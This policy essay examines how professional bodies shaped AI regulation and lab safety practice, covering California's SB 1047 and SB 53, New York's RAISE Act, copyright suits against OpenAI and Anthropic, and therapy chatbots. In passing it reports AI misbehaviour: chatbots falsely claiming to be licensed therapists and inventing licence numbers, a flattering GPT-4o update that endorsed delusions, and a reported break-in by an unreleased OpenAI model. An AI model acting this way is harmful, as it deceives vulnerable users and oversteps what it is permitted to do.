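Signing the replica bills may have made it a little easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047. Before he announced his decision, a person in touch with the bill's celebrity supporters told The Verge that some of them felt he had "played them" by signing the replica bills with such fanfare. There is no proof that he intended this, but his veto message cited the bills he had just signed on specific, known risks as part of California's response to AI.

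### SB 53: a narrower law, without the actors

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, partly on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first one. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. It does not forbid a lab to release a dangerous model or require outside audits.

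The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) sets out the main duties, which fall most heavily on developers that have trained a model above the old 10^26 threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they take account of technical standards. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report covering their assessment of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage.

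The law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including models they haven't released to the public. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law protects employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers.

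SB 53 makes the promises in a lab's framework enforceable. If a lab promises to test for biological-weapons risks before every release and then skips a test, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The lab can still rewrite its framework to promise less, and for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is only 0.2% of that revenue. The law nevertheless binds labs on frontier safety practices, which neither Hollywood contract does.

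Few professional bodies took an interest in SB 53. Its final list of supporters, dated September 9, 2025, includes the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the Iron Workers, but not SAG-AFTRA. Neither that list nor the June 2024 list for SB 1047 includes the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, or IEEE-USA, which represents electrical engineers. No medical association or teachers' union is on either list. None of these bodies registered opposition either. The opponents were mostly business groups, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

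Such lists can miss late support, as the one for SB 1047 missed SAG-AFTRA's. Even so, the computing societies' silence is striking, because their members know far more than actors do about testing software. One likely reason is that prominent AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it while Fei-Fei Li opposed it, and a society with members on both sides would have struggled to agree on a position. Doctors had other priorities, including a bill on health insurers' use of AI.

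SAG-AFTRA had meanwhile returned to issues closer to its members' work. In March 2025 it helped launch AB 412, a bill that would make AI developers disclose more about the copyrighted material they train on. It sponsored the bill with associations of voice actors and concept artists (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). In October it praised Newsom for signing SB 683, a law protecting performers' likenesses (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*).

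The union may still have helped SB 53 indirectly, by making it harder for Newsom to drop the subject after his veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action quoted Wiener's tribute to campaigners "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists". But the coalition also claimed support from more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and 77% of California voters, so it is hard to say what the actors added. When SB 53 became law, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) credited Wiener and three advocacy groups, none of them a professional body, with leading the campaign.

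### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it was not stricter than California's law in every respect. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* points out that the bill's threshold for critical harm was 100 casualties, twice the figure in SB 53.

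Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it on December 19, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports. The changes removed the prohibition, but the law is still tougher than California's in some ways. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, labs must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the developers, will enforce the law and can issue further rules. Under the agreement with Hochul, the law was to take effect in January 2027.

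One professional body, the Public Employees Federation, did support the RAISE Act. The union represents professional, scientific and technical staff who work for New York State. Its leader, Wayne Spence, and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, argued in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025) that the basic function of any public employee is to keep the public protected and healthy. This argument suits a safety law better than SAG-AFTRA's did because it is based on the members' work for the public rather than on a harm the law would not address.

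Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) presented the law to dancers as a step towards protecting "cultural and other workers", although the act addressed severe harm from frontier models. In an August letter to Hochul, SAG-AFTRA (2025) asked for a different law, one requiring advertisers to disclose their use of synthetic performers. Hochul signed that bill and another on replicas of dead performers at the union's New York office in December (NYC CLC, *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*).

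An opinion piece and an appeal to dancers are weak evidence of influence over Governor Hochul. California's law probably mattered more, because once Newsom had signed SB 53, Hochul could approve similar rules for companies that already had to follow California's.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal officials to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

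On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that would replace state rules with national ones, and asked Congress to put it into law. SAG-AFTRA welcomed it that month. In the statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*, the union used the words "strongly support" for the framework's call for a federal law against abusive digital replicas, but the headline applies them to the whole framework. The union also agreed that the courts should settle disputes over training on copyrighted work, and it urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. It did not address the pre-emption of state rules in the quoted remarks.

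That omission matters because a broad federal override could remove laws like the one the union asked Newsom to sign in 2024. The union has good reasons to want a national rule on replicas, since an actor's face can circulate in all fifty states. The NO FAKES Act would override some state replica laws. If Congress offered that act in a package that also cancelled SB 53, SAG-AFTRA would have to decide how much it cared about catastrophic risk, because accepting would bring its members a definite benefit while everyone lost SB 53's protections.

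### What the bodies and the labs spend

Federal disclosure filings give a rough idea of who can afford a long lobbying campaign in Washington. The American Medical Association reported spending more than $20 million on lobbying in 2024. OpenAI reported $1.76 million that year, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000. The two labs each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024. SAG-AFTRA spends far less than the medical association.

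By this measure, the doctors' association could outspend OpenAI and Anthropic combined several times over. But the filings cover every subject a body lobbies on, including Medicare payments, where doctors have a lot at stake. The totals also leave out state lobbying, including lobbying on SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

They also don't include money for election campaigns. In August 2025, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who was by then running for Congress.

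## The Authors Guild and the copyright suits

A professional body that cannot persuade a governor can still sue, and a lab must answer the complaint or lose by default. The Authors Guild, a voluntary association of published writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023 for copying books to train its models. The judge had not decided the case by late November 2026. By then, a related suit against Anthropic had ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known in American copyright law.

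### What a court can order, and for whom

A copyright owner who wins can recover lost income and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages instead, which don't require proof of loss. Statutory damages usually run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a lab that has copied hundreds of thousands of books could owe a very large sum.

A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, and punish a company that disobeys. It can order the destruction of infringing copies and things used to make them. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI three months after the guild did, asked the court to have the GPT models destroyed as well as the training data.

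Before trial, in a process called discovery, each side must hand over documents relevant to the claims and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. A lab can't withhold a relevant email just because it is embarrassing.

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. An association can often sue on behalf of an injured member, but copyright law lets only the legal or beneficial owner of a right sue over its infringement. The Authors Guild had earlier sued HathiTrust, a digital library. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York held in that case that the guild could not enforce its members' copyrights for them.

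The Authors Guild therefore needed copyrights of its own to join the suit against OpenAI as a plaintiff, though it could have organised and paid for the suit without them. In its *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the guild relied on its copyrights in eleven works, including mysteries by Mignon Eberhart, who died in 1996.

### *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*

Seventeen authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin, sued alongside the guild. They asked for damages and a permanent injunction on behalf of a class of fiction writers. In December 2023 they added Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant. A dozen similar cases were consolidated in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

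That October, Stein allowed the authors to pursue their claim that ChatGPT's answers infringed their copyrights. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two answers about Martin's novels. He also refused to strike the authors' claims about OpenAI's downloads from pirate libraries.

The main dispute is over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. In its brief, OpenAI (2026) argues that it used books to learn general patterns of language, and that ChatGPT almost never repeats them. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 passages from the plaintiffs' books. The longest was 122 words.

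The authors' expert instead fed the models passages from the books and told them to continue them word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest extract he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. This is compatible with the other result, because he tested what a determined user can extract rather than what ordinary use produces.

The guild argues more broadly that AI-written books will take readers from human authors even if they copy no sentences. OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect anyone from competition by new works. The guild also argues in its *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) that downloading books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, was illegal whatever OpenAI did with them afterwards.

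Both sides asked Stein on September 4, 2026 to rule without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including one supporting the authors from SAG-AFTRA and the two Writers Guilds. Another writers' organisation, the Authors Alliance, supported OpenAI. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in late November that the parties had filed their last briefs and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6, while the newest model in the case is GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

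The guild has so far won no money or injunction from OpenAI, and it is hard to show that the suit changed the company's products. In its complaint, the guild noted that ChatGPT had recently stopped quoting books at length, and suggested that this was probably a response to activism like its open letter of June 2023. OpenAI says it had been working on the problem since at least 2019, when it began removing repeated passages from its training data. It later trained its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and added a filter that checks their output. The letter may have sped this up, but OpenAI already had reasons to do it.

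There is better evidence that fear of liability affected OpenAI before anyone sued. According to the guild's brief, the company deleted its Library Genesis files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. They are the only training collections it has deleted. By then it had already used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

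In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and left that claim for a jury. His view of training is not settled law. Two days after his ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that AI training would often badly damage the market for the works it used.

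After the ruling, Bartz and the other plaintiffs could not stop Anthropic from training on lawfully acquired books unless they won an appeal. But they still had a strong claim over piracy, and in July Alsup let them pursue it for a large class of authors and publishers. After removing duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration, the lawyers listed 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work, or $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. With a trial set for December 1, 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

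That comes to about $3,000 per book, which authors and publishers usually split equally. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026, after Alsup retired. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that claimants filed claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3%, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. They were to receive a first payment of $2,203.56 per work in the week of November 23, and the rest after Anthropic's stock market listing that month.

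The other terms were modest. According to slides from the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them. It also certified that it had not trained any commercial model on those files, so it could comply without withdrawing or retraining Claude. In return, the authors gave up claims over past copying but can still sue over future copying or what Claude writes.

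The Authors Guild was not a plaintiff in the Anthropic case, but the plaintiffs' law firms also represented it against OpenAI. According to *Judge: Anthropic's $1.5B settlement is being shoved “down the throat of authors”*, the guild also consulted on the case and sat on a working group that helped allocate the money between authors and publishers. The class lawyers received its members' details under a court order, and the guild held a webinar to explain how to claim.

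Fortune (2025) reports that Alsup worried the guild and the publishers' association were working "behind the scenes" in ways that could pressure authors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* reports that he also ruled out paying the extra lawyers from the settlement fund. Bartz, Graeber, Johnson and their lawyers won the settlement, and the guild probably helped many authors collect their money.

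### What the settlement cost, and what it deterred

Anthropic said that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $5 billion in August 2025. The settlement payment was about 30% of that figure. On September 2, three days before the parties filed the settlement terms, the company announced that it was raising $13 billion from investors.

Anthropic's rapid growth soon made the $1.5 billion settlement easier to afford. By April 2026 its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, so the settlement equalled about 5% of a year's revenue, or 18 days' sales. Anthropic also paid in instalments, with only $300 million due in 2025 and the remaining $1.2 billion due after the final approval in July 2026.

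Even so, the settlement gives labs a strong reason not to pirate books, since a pirated copy costs $3,000 in damages and a used copy to scan might cost $20. In the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Lawsuit Update*, the guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said she hoped that AI companies would also start asking permission for the works they use. But Alsup's ruling lets a lab train without permission on a book it has bought. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed this part of the ruling after the settlement, according to Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025).

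There is little sign that the case deterred anything beyond piracy. Labs may now keep better records of where their training data comes from, which could help a lab that wants to exclude papers on dangerous pathogens. But the settlement does not require that.

### A court order to keep filters in place

Music publishers obtained something closer to a safety measure. Universal, Concord, ABKCO and several affiliates sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a plaintiff until the case ends. The publishers are companies, not a professional body, but a guild that owned copyrights could seek the same relief.

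At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that Anthropic and the publishers agree on part of the preliminary injunction motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024). Lee signed the *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on January 2. Anthropic must keep its existing filters against copyrighted output and apply them consistently to new models and products. It may change them as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, and the court can enforce the agreement.

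The publishers can therefore go to a judge if Anthropic is slow to reply, an option SAG-AFTRA did not have under its joint statement with OpenAI. But Anthropic may reply that it does not intend to fix a problem, and the publishers then have to ask the court to intervene. The order sets no test for whether the filters have weakened, and the complaints procedure lasts only as long as the lawsuit.

Anthropic told the press that the agreement was consistent with its existing priorities, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*. So the publishers probably did not get a new filter, but they made it harder for Anthropic to weaken the existing one, even though the strength of their case was uncertain. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the judge later dismissed several of their claims but let them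 amend them, and that amended claims were proceeding by October.

A similar order could cover filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's board could not amend such an order the way it can amend the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. But it would be hard to find a plaintiff who could bring the case.

### Could a professional body sue over weak safety testing?

If a lab released a model without properly testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, a medical association could argue that its members would have to treat the victims of an attack. A federal court would almost certainly find this injury too speculative to give the association standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a group of medical associations challenged looser rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, partly because their members might have to treat women with complications.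 The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, and added that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against the thing it opposes.

The association's case against the lab would be weaker still, because a stranger would first have to misuse the model. A related problem arises in the OpenAI litigation, where *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms", meaning damage to the whole market for books. The risk of a pandemic is even more collective, and no one holds a right in public health comparable to an author's copyright in a book.

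A person or company that a model has already harmed has a much better claim. Hugging Face, for example, could point to the break-in by OpenAI's unreleased model. Parents can sue a chatbot maker over a child's death, and a company can sue over costs it blames on a chatbot's unlicensed legal advice, though those cases concern how a released product behaves. If an AI-assisted cyberattack closed a hospital, its doctors might sue for lost income and demand the lab's test results in discovery. The prospect of such suits gives labs a reason to test carefully. That incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because the damages from a pandemic, for instance, could exceed what any company is able to pay.

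California's courts may offer a way to sue earlier. They do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, and the state's Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff that has lost money or property to seek an injunction against an unlawful business practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna under that law. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours helping doctors respond to an Aetna policy that discouraged referrals outside its network, and the court counted that time as a loss.

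A professional body that already worked on AI risks could try the same argument. If a lab skipped a test promised in its safety framework, it might have broken SB 53, and the body could claim for the staff time it spent responding. The lab would answer that SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties. A court would have to decide whether the legislature also meant to bar private suits for an injunction.

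Anthropic's stock market listing also gives investors a way to sue if the company misleads them about something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. A pension fund for actors or doctors could therefore have a claim over false statements about safety testing, but it would be suing as a shareholder and would normally receive money rather than a say over future tests.

Even a successful plaintiff might not be able to tell the public what it had learned. Parties usually exchange sensitive documents under a protective order, which limits who may see them. An order by Wang (2025) in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* shows that the two sides argued over OpenAI's use of the "attorneys' eyes only" label. Documents filed to support a motion are more likely to become public, but judges can allow redactions. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright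 case* (2026) describes black bars over executives' internal comments in the September filings. Even the number of books OpenAI downloaded is blacked out in the guild's own brief.

Some revealing material does become public. Anyone can read in that brief that OpenAI's head of writing quality considered the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". But a judge would have a stronger reason to seal the results of a biological-weapons test, since publishing them might help an attacker. Plaintiffs also can't demand documents that are irrelevant to their claims. In its brief, OpenAI mentions its safety evaluations as part of a short account of how it prepares models for release, but a novelist suing over a copied book has no obvious right to the results.

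Tobacco litigation is the best precedent for using lawsuits to improve safety. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the cigarette companies to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. Researchers and regulators used these for years to show what the companies had known about the dangers of smoking. A settlement can include terms that a judge might not order after a trial, so a body with one sound claim against a lab could ask for outside testing, or for the publication of safety results with the dangerous details removed. Anthropic's willingness to pay $1.5 billion to settle suggests that a lab facing a jury would at least consider such terms.

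But Minnesota had standing because it had already paid to treat sick smokers. A professional body would probably also have to wait for harm, or sue over something else and give up part of that claim's value in exchange for safety measures. The authors suing Anthropic had an unusually strong claim, and they took money. Their lawyers had a duty to the class, and a judge would have been right to object if they had given up $500 per book in exchange for better tests of Claude's knowledge of pathogens. A body suing only for itself would be freer to make that trade, but the Authors Guild would have little to trade because it owns only eleven books.

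Delay would be a problem even for a plaintiff with standing. A suit as slow as the guild's would produce a ruling on a dangerous model three years after its release, when the lab might already have replaced it. A preliminary injunction can come much sooner, but the plaintiff must show that it will probably win and that it faces irreparable harm in the meantime. State legislators could help by letting professional bodies sue to enforce a lab's safety framework and by setting short deadlines for a hearing.

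## Psychologists and chatbots that act as therapists

The American Psychological Association is the largest association of psychologists in the United States. It cannot license or ban a therapist, since state boards do that, and its copyrights in journals and books give it no claim against a chatbot that poses as a psychologist. When chatbots began to present themselves as psychologists, the association complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Over the next two years several states restricted AI therapy, and OpenAI added conversations with distressed users to the tests it runs on new models. Bereaved families were suing chatbot companies during the same period, which makes the association's effect hard to measure.

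### A complaint about false credentials

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which lets users write a short description of a character and then chat with it. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of these characters. Plaintiffs filed a second suit in Texas in December, arguing among other things that the site's many "therapist" characters broke state laws against practising without a licence.

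The association wrote to the FTC that same month. Harrison Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots Claiming to Offer Therapy* that the two lawsuits prompted the letter. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, argued that chatbots posing as qualified psychologists were a form of deception that fell "squarely within the mission of the FTC". This was a sensible argument, because the agency can act against a false claim of a licence without deciding whether chatbot counselling works or proving that it has hurt anyone.

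Character.AI replied that a notice under every chat told users to treat the characters as fiction. The company had revised that notice after the first lawsuit but before the association wrote its letter. It had also added a warning to characters with words like "psychologist" or "doctor" in their names. But when Harrison Dupré asked a popular therapist character whether it was an AI, it answered, "I am a real-life trained therapist."

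In February 2025 Evans took the complaint to an FTC panel. According to The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders*, he warned that chatbots programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, rather than challenge it as a therapist would, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. This problem is harder to deal with than false credentials, for which a company can add a label or a filter. The tendency to agree with users comes from training, and the company has to test for it before release to know that it is there.

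OpenAI ran into this problem two months later, in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering that it endorsed users' delusions. The company withdrew the update within days of release and announced in May that it would treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. That changed how it made release decisions, but OpenAI did not mention psychologists in its explanation, which was that users had complained and that it had overruled some of its own testers, who thought the model seemed slightly off.

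### The appeal to the licensing boards

On June 10, 2025, 22 organisations sent a complaint to the FTC and to the attorney general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), accuses Character.AI and Meta of facilitating unlicensed practice. Both companies host characters that users design, Meta through its AI Studio. The American Psychological Association received a copy of the complaint but did not sign it. Two unions with professional members signed: the AFT, which represents teachers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers, whose members include therapists.

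The groups had tested the most popular therapy character on each site. Character.AI's had more than 46 million interactions and promised confidentiality, although the company's terms allowed it to use chats for marketing and product development. The Meta character gave licence details for Washington, New York and Maryland, and then for 33 other jurisdictions.

A licensing board would first have to decide who was practising therapy, and the companies could blame the user who had designed the character. The groups therefore designed a "trauma therapist" themselves and wrote in its description that it had no licence. When they asked about its credentials, the chatbot still produced a North Carolina licence number. This is good evidence that the false claims came from the company's model and not from the user's instructions.

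A board would still have to apply a law written for human practitioners to a software company. It would also have to avoid breaking antitrust law, which North Carolina's dental board was found to have violated when it tried to stop unlicensed teeth-whitening. State attorneys general have an easier route, because they can use ordinary consumer protection law. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI had been deceptively marketed as mental health tools. The investigation closely matches the subject of the complaint, though Paxton had been investigating Character.AI over children's safety since December 2024.

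### What the FTC's orders compelled

In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to answer the agency's questions in writing within 45 days. If a company refuses to answer a 6(b) order, a court can order it to comply and it may owe a daily fine.

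According to the FTC's announcement, the questions covered how the companies make money from users' attention, how they approve characters, and how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment". By asking about testing before deployment, the FTC was asking several frontier labs to account for part of their release process. But a 6(b) order only requires companies to provide information, so a company that ran no tests could comply fully by reporting that.

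The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and reported on them in September 2024. At that pace, its chatbot report would arrive in 2029. The companies' answers may be useful sooner, because the agency's lawyers can use them to decide whom to investigate.

The orders are weak evidence of the association's influence. They came nine months after its letter, and the announcement is about children and companion chatbots. It doesn't mention the association or chatbots posing as therapists. Two events in August 2025 made the subject urgent and more likely prompted the orders. Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, sued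 OpenAI. The association may still have helped prepare the agency's staff for the subject.

The FTC has since opened an investigation. Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* reports that a spokesperson confirmed it, and the New York Post reported that it had been going on for months. On October 15, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents. Such an investigation can end in a lawsuit or a binding settlement, which a 6(b) study by itself cannot. There is no sign that psychologists had anything to do with the FTC's investigation.

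### Illinois bans AI therapy

State legislators moved faster than the FTC. In August 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect immediately. The act prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy in the state, including therapy by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but they may not let it counsel clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state's professional licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

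The bill's most visible professional backer was the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. Its members had an interest in the result, since the act reserves paid work for them. That does not make the act wrong, but it is a reason to examine the ban's drawbacks. In March 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. People with depression who used it improved much more than people on a waiting list. Illinois residents who cannot find or afford a therapist may lose access to such products. The American Psychological Association takes a less restrictive position than the act. Its senior director of health care innovation, Vaile Wright, told Mashable that the aim should be to get people "access to the right products".

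The act did change what some companies do. Ash, an app built for AI therapy, stopped serving users in Illinois. But the act has much less effect on frontier labs, because it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. If a man in Chicago tells it about his panic attacks every night, OpenAI can argue that it never offered him therapy. A lab can therefore comply with the act by advertising its model carefully, without changing or testing it.

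Nevada and Utah had passed narrower laws on mental health chatbots earlier in 2025. California followed Illinois in October with two laws of its own. AB 489 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed clinician, and lets the boards that license health professionals enforce this against the developer. This answers the question that the consumer groups' complaint had left to the boards. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets users sue an operator if its violation of the law injures them. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists New York and Connecticut as other states with laws on companion chatbots.

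State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose argues that many copy measures that failed on social media, such as age checks, and that companies may soon face different rules in every state. That burden could push a company to follow one standard nationwide, perhaps the strictest state's. It could also strengthen the case for Congress to override state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk.

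### OpenAI's clinicians and their tests

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%. Psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors who compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The experts agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

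These percentages matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI also expanded its testing of new models, which already covered how they handled suicide and self-harm. It created test sets for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, and announced that it would run them on future models before release. Later versions of the tests simulate a long conversation with a distressed user. This is an improvement on grading a single reply, since a chatbot might respond well to a first mention of suicide but help write a suicide note forty messages later.

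On September 23, 2026, the company published a larger test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies rather than everyday conversations, such as ones about stress or a difficult relationship. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the new test, and any lab can use it. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short machine-written item on a Chinese news site, reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. The experts came from 22 countries, and the simulated users include teenagers, adults and people caring for someone else.

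Weighted criteria work like a marking scheme. Suppose a teenager writes that her friends would be better off without her. Clinicians might give a reply many points for asking directly whether she is thinking of suicide, give it fewer for suggesting she talk to a trusted adult, and deduct points for lecturing her. The model's score is the share of available points it earns. OpenAI has included MentalHealthBench in its release documents since October, beginning with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

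A high score would show that a model's replies match what clinicians think a good reply contains, but showing that users get better would take a trial with real people. Since the test is public, labs might also train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, and raise their scores without improving the models' behaviour in other conversations. OpenAI decides both what the test covers and what to do about a poor result.

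Outside researchers have reported mixed results for current models. *K-Bench* (2026), which simulates conversations of up to 20 turns about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug use, found that they can perform "remarkably well". But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Both findings can be true, because recognising that someone is in danger is a separate skill from getting them to call a helpline.

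The most extensive independent evaluation comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced users' delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36% and almost never encouraged suicide, but many still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves.

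### Credit for the changes

The companies' first steps, and their explanations for them, point more clearly to the families than to a professional association as the main cause of these improvements. OpenAI published a long account of its plans for users in crisis on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, and referred to recent "heartbreaking cases". It announced parental controls a week later. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats that same month, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

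Press coverage also mattered. *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* (Wilkins, 2025) reported in July 2025 that people in the industry had begun to speak out after a prominent OpenAI investor appeared to have a breakdown linked to ChatGPT. This would have been harder for a lab's executives to ignore than a letter to a regulator in Washington.

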